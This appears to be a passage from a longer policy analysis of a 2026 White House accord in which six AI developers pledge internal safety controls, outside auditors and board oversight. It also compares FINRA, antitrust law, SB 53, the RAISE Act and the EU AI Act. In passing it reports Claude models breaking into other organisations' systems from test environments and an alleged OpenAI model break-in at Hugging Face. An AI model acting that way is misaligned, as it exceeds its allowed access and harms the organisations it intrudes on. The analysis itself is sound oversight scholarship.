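In October 2026 METR had employee-like access to only one developer, but that developer's main American competitors had just promised to accept some outside scrutiny too. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page agreement also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have an outsider assess whether its safety controls work. The accord comes closer to promising an audit than the pledges of 2023 and 2024, because those dealt mainly with testing models.

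### Who signed and what they promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the earlier pledges, did not sign this one. Neither did Mistral or any Chinese developer.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company commits to four steps:

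1. It will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team will make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are working as intended.
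4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording about hacking with accidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment.

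Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before.

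### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates. Within days Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and that evening the White House published the deadlines they had agreed on. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

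| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when they will be ready | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

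A date makes a promise easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative, though nothing on the list requires the company to name its auditor.

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need even minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The auditors will therefore start work while the company that pays them is still writing the standard. The first board review will probably cover few audit findings. Most of the new auditors will have about a month, whereas METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, a company it already knew well.

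Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are meant to monitor.

### How the audit would work

The company picks the auditor, agrees the scope, pays the fee and can presumably end the contract. Gujarat's factories had the same powers, and their auditors hid most violations. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Nothing in the text would stop a firm from auditing safety controls it had helped the company to design.

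The accord allows an "evaluator" to do the job, so it isn't clear whether a company has to use an auditor. Anthropic has already named METR's work as part of keeping its promise. The December list uses the word "hire", but METR takes no money from AI companies, so they can't hire it in the usual sense. A strict reading would favour a paid consultancy over METR, the evaluator with the strongest claim to financial independence.

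A less obvious weakness of the standard is that auditors will assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Under xAI's 2025 safety framework, a model could pass one honesty test while being dishonest nearly half the time, and an auditor could truthfully report that xAI applied this rule as intended. Such an audit is useful for catching a company that ignores its own procedures, but it doesn't test whether those procedures were too lax from the start.

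In January, Brundage and colleagues had recommended that every frontier developer meet the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and that the most advanced developers aim for the next level soon. They wanted audits to cover models in internal use, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. The signatories could have set a better standard by naming one of these levels as their target.

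Instead, the industry will probably write its own. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) offers some guidance on outside assessors but expressly leaves out broader auditing practices and checks on regulatory compliance, which is roughly the work the accord's auditors will have to do. The forum's members also differ from the accord's signatories. In 2025 they included Microsoft and Amazon, which have not signed the accord, but not Nvidia or xAI, which have.

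Only the board committee is certain to read an auditor's report. The signatories say the four steps will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the accord doesn't require anyone to show either group what the auditor found, so they may learn only that an auditor exists. Desai thinks business customers need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out, because readers can easily mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

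If the audit finds a problem, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. Nobody outside the company has any part in this process. It could work well where the directors are willing to confront management, but at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can remove the directors who would have to overrule him.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, doesn't require auditors' findings to be published, and sets no deadline for completing an audit. The auditors may still help a company that wants to find its mistakes. METR's questions led Anthropic to discover a mistake about how it had trained its models, and an auditor who reports only to the board could do the same for another company. But a finding that only the board sees doesn't raise the detection probability, q, so it gives a careless company no new reason to behave.

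Financial auditing has a simple remedy for part of this problem. A company listed on an American stock exchange must announce its auditor's resignation or dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for safety auditors would reveal no dangerous details about a model. It would let an auditor put pressure on a company by threatening to leave, and would make it embarrassing for the company to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

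Some of the people asking for stricter rules are auditors. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors stand to gain if companies have to buy more expensive audits, but they are probably right, since such undercutting happened in Gujarat.

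Desai sees promise in a new joint assessment from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, but warns that better methods alone cannot guarantee credible results. The assessment combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing suits AI better than an annual audit because a company may replace its model several times a year. But a product designed for businesses that use AI agents would need a lot more work before it could assess a developer's most dangerous unreleased models.

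### The case for starting with promises

After the signing, Zuckerberg told reporters, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do." The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways because it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions open.

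One argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. If Congress wrote detailed rules now, they might lock in a bad method for years, whereas companies can change a voluntary method after trying it for a few months. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, whose report was less than two years old.

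Voluntary practice has also become law before. Companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California required the largest developers to do so. Legislators found it easier to require what several companies were already doing.

The accord could matter in court even if Congress never acts. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what the rest of the industry does. Once the six leading companies have declared audits and board oversight "critical to ensuring a safe future", a developer that skipped them would find it harder to argue that they were unnecessary, even if it didn't sign the accord. Judges may also require more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 American case, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs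 had no working radios, even though most tugs had none.

Critics fear that the promises will replace legislation rather than lead to it. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself could reduce the risks. Trump gave critics some reason for this fear on the day he signed the accord, when he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised that the government would not support guardrails. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code may likewise have begun as a way to prevent regulation.

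The companies could settle much of this argument by endorsing a bill that made the four steps compulsory. A developer that signed to avoid regulation would oppose such a law, but one that intends to keep its promise should welcome it, because it would place the same burden on Microsoft, Amazon and any newcomer.

### Hassabis's standards body

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different design, a standards body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). CNN reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release (summarised in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The talks grew out of Hassabis's essay and began before September's arguments about slowing down. The accord, signed two weeks later, created no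 such body, but its promise to meet regularly and agree on standards preserves a small part of the idea.

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, but it writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its disciplinary actions are public, and anybody can look up a broker's history online. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its decisions.

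This design is stronger on each weak point of the accord's audit clause. One body would set the standard for everyone, so two companies could not keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. It could choose the inspectors or at least approve them. It would also learn about every company's conduct, so it would be well placed to tell each developer whether the others are complying.

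FINRA's power comes mainly from a law that requires almost every firm dealing in securities with the public to belong to it. Expulsion therefore ends a firm's business. An AI body without such a law would need something else to make membership valuable, and there are a few candidates:

- Governments could buy AI only from members in good standing. This would be quick to arrange, but the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for insisting on restrictions, so officials may not always favour the most careful supplier.
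- Insurers could cover only members, as the nuclear industry's insurer might do if an operator left INPO. That requires insurers willing to cover AI at all.
- A law could give members some protection in lawsuits, which a company would lose on expulsion. Victims of an accident might then pay for the body's mistakes.
- Suppliers of chips and computing power could refuse to serve companies outside the body. This would be the most powerful sanction and the hardest to make legal.

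The repeated game gives a rough estimate of how much expulsion could add. In the first example, a company gained 2 by cheating and lost 8 if caught, so q had to be at least 0.25. If expulsion left the company with no earnings, it would lose 12, the full value of its future business, and the required q would fall to about 0.17. With a two-round suspension, after which everybody goes back to cooperating, it would lose only about 4.3, and q would have to be 0.46. When the prize is a decisive lead (T = 15), the gain from cheating is 12, so even complete and permanent expulsion deters cheating only if detection is certain.

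It may also be hard to expel a company when there are so few. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and customers of an expelled broker can move to another one. Expelling Google or OpenAI would disrupt a large part of the economy, and both companies would know the body was reluctant to do it. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a delay to one model's release, would be more credible.

FINRA's record gives another reason for caution. Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm was a member of FINRA and of its predecessor, in which Madoff had held senior positions. Inspectors visited the firm regularly, but his Ponzi scheme, the largest in history, came to light only when he confessed in 2008. FINRA's own review the next year found that inspectors had come across suspicious facts and not pursued them. They had mostly looked at the brokerage, while the fraud was in a part of the business that FINRA did not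 regulate. An AI body that tested only models due for release could similarly miss a stronger model that a company was using internally.

### Why rivals cannot simply shut out a cheat

Trump predicted that the companies will police each other, but competition law limits how they can do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to deal with another company is a classic example. Nvidia may decide on its own to stop selling chips to a developer it considers careless, but if Nvidia, Google and OpenAI agreed to cut off xAI until it passed an audit, xAI could sue them for three times its losses.

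Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copies of their work, even though the guild said it was fighting piracy. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that competing on price would lead engineers to design unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. That ruling poses a problem for any private agreement to slow down AI development, because the main argument for slowing down is that competition makes the technology dangerous.

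The law leaves room for cooperation on safety. Competitors can usually agree on technical standards, have products tested against them and publish truthful results, as long as the process is fair and the standard isn't a pretext for excluding somebody. They can also generally expel a member that breaks the rules. The Supreme Court explained in 1985 that expulsion is most suspect when the group has market power or controls something a company needs in order to compete. Expulsion is therefore legally riskiest when it would be an effective deterrent.

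In 1963 the court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their private telephone and telegraph links with a Dallas broker without giving him a reason or a hearing. Requiring a fair hearing slows punishment, but it also protects honest companies from false alarms.

The president's signature on the accord doesn't change this, since officials cannot exempt companies from the Sherman Act by approving their conduct. Congress can grant exemptions, and FINRA can punish its members because a statute gives it that role under the SEC's supervision. Without such a statute, the safest arrangement is for an independent evaluator to publish its findings and for each customer, insurer, supplier and government department to decide for itself how to respond. Sanctions that arise this way are lawful, but nobody can guarantee a company in advance that they will happen.

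### What the law adds

Three sets of rules already give some of these promises legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its strictest duties to frontier model developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice shows them how to comply. The code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

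| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Large developers must publish their approach to it and how far they used it for each new model | Much as in California | Companies that follow the code must use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| False statements | Forbids materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework | The state can sue over false statements | The European Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information |
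| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Written to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Neither of the two American laws requires an audit. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. The accord therefore sets a higher standard for the six companies on audits than California law does, although California can punish companies that break its rules.

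SB 53 combines a duty to publish with a ban on false statements. A ban alone would encourage companies to say nothing, and a duty to publish would achieve little if they could make things up. Together they make published statements more believable to rivals and customers, because a careless company now takes a legal risk if it copies a careful one's claims. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. So if Google wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework and then failed to have one, the state could fine it, even though the accord itself is voluntary. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the audit out of its framework, but outsiders could see the omission.

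SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption would probably cover Anthropic's August statement about how much AI had sped up its research, even though the statement sounded more certain than the company's private estimate. xAI's reported July 2026 launch of Grok 4.5 without a system card would be a clearer test of the law, if the company published no equivalent report elsewhere.

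The fines under California's SB 53 are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law does more by protecting employees who report serious dangers and by allowing the attorney general to demand documents that a journalist would never see. A court's finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk would also be much harder to dismiss than a campaigner's complaint, and large customers might act on it.

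Victims can also use the law in other cases. A class action over the break-in at Hugging Face accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer crime statute. Duball reports that the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot claim as a defense that its models acted on their own. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors can price that kind of risk more easily than a poor safety grade.

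European fines can be much larger. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $10.5 billion for Google's parent company, based on its 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the company withdraw it. But the Commission's code lets a company go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do this work. Companies send their full safety reports to the Commission but have to publish only summaries, and only when publication helps reduce the risk. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both are still subject to the Act.

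The American laws may not last in their present form. The Trump administration planned to have the Commerce Department identify "onerous" state AI laws for the Justice Department to challenge, and to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that parts of this plan were behind schedule. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court, Congress or a federal regulator with the necessary authority overrides them.

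A federal law could replace the two state laws with a single standard, either stronger or weaker. OpenAI was backing a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act in September, according to Rubio-Licht. But two weeks later, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to legislation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The six companies should have hired their auditors by then.
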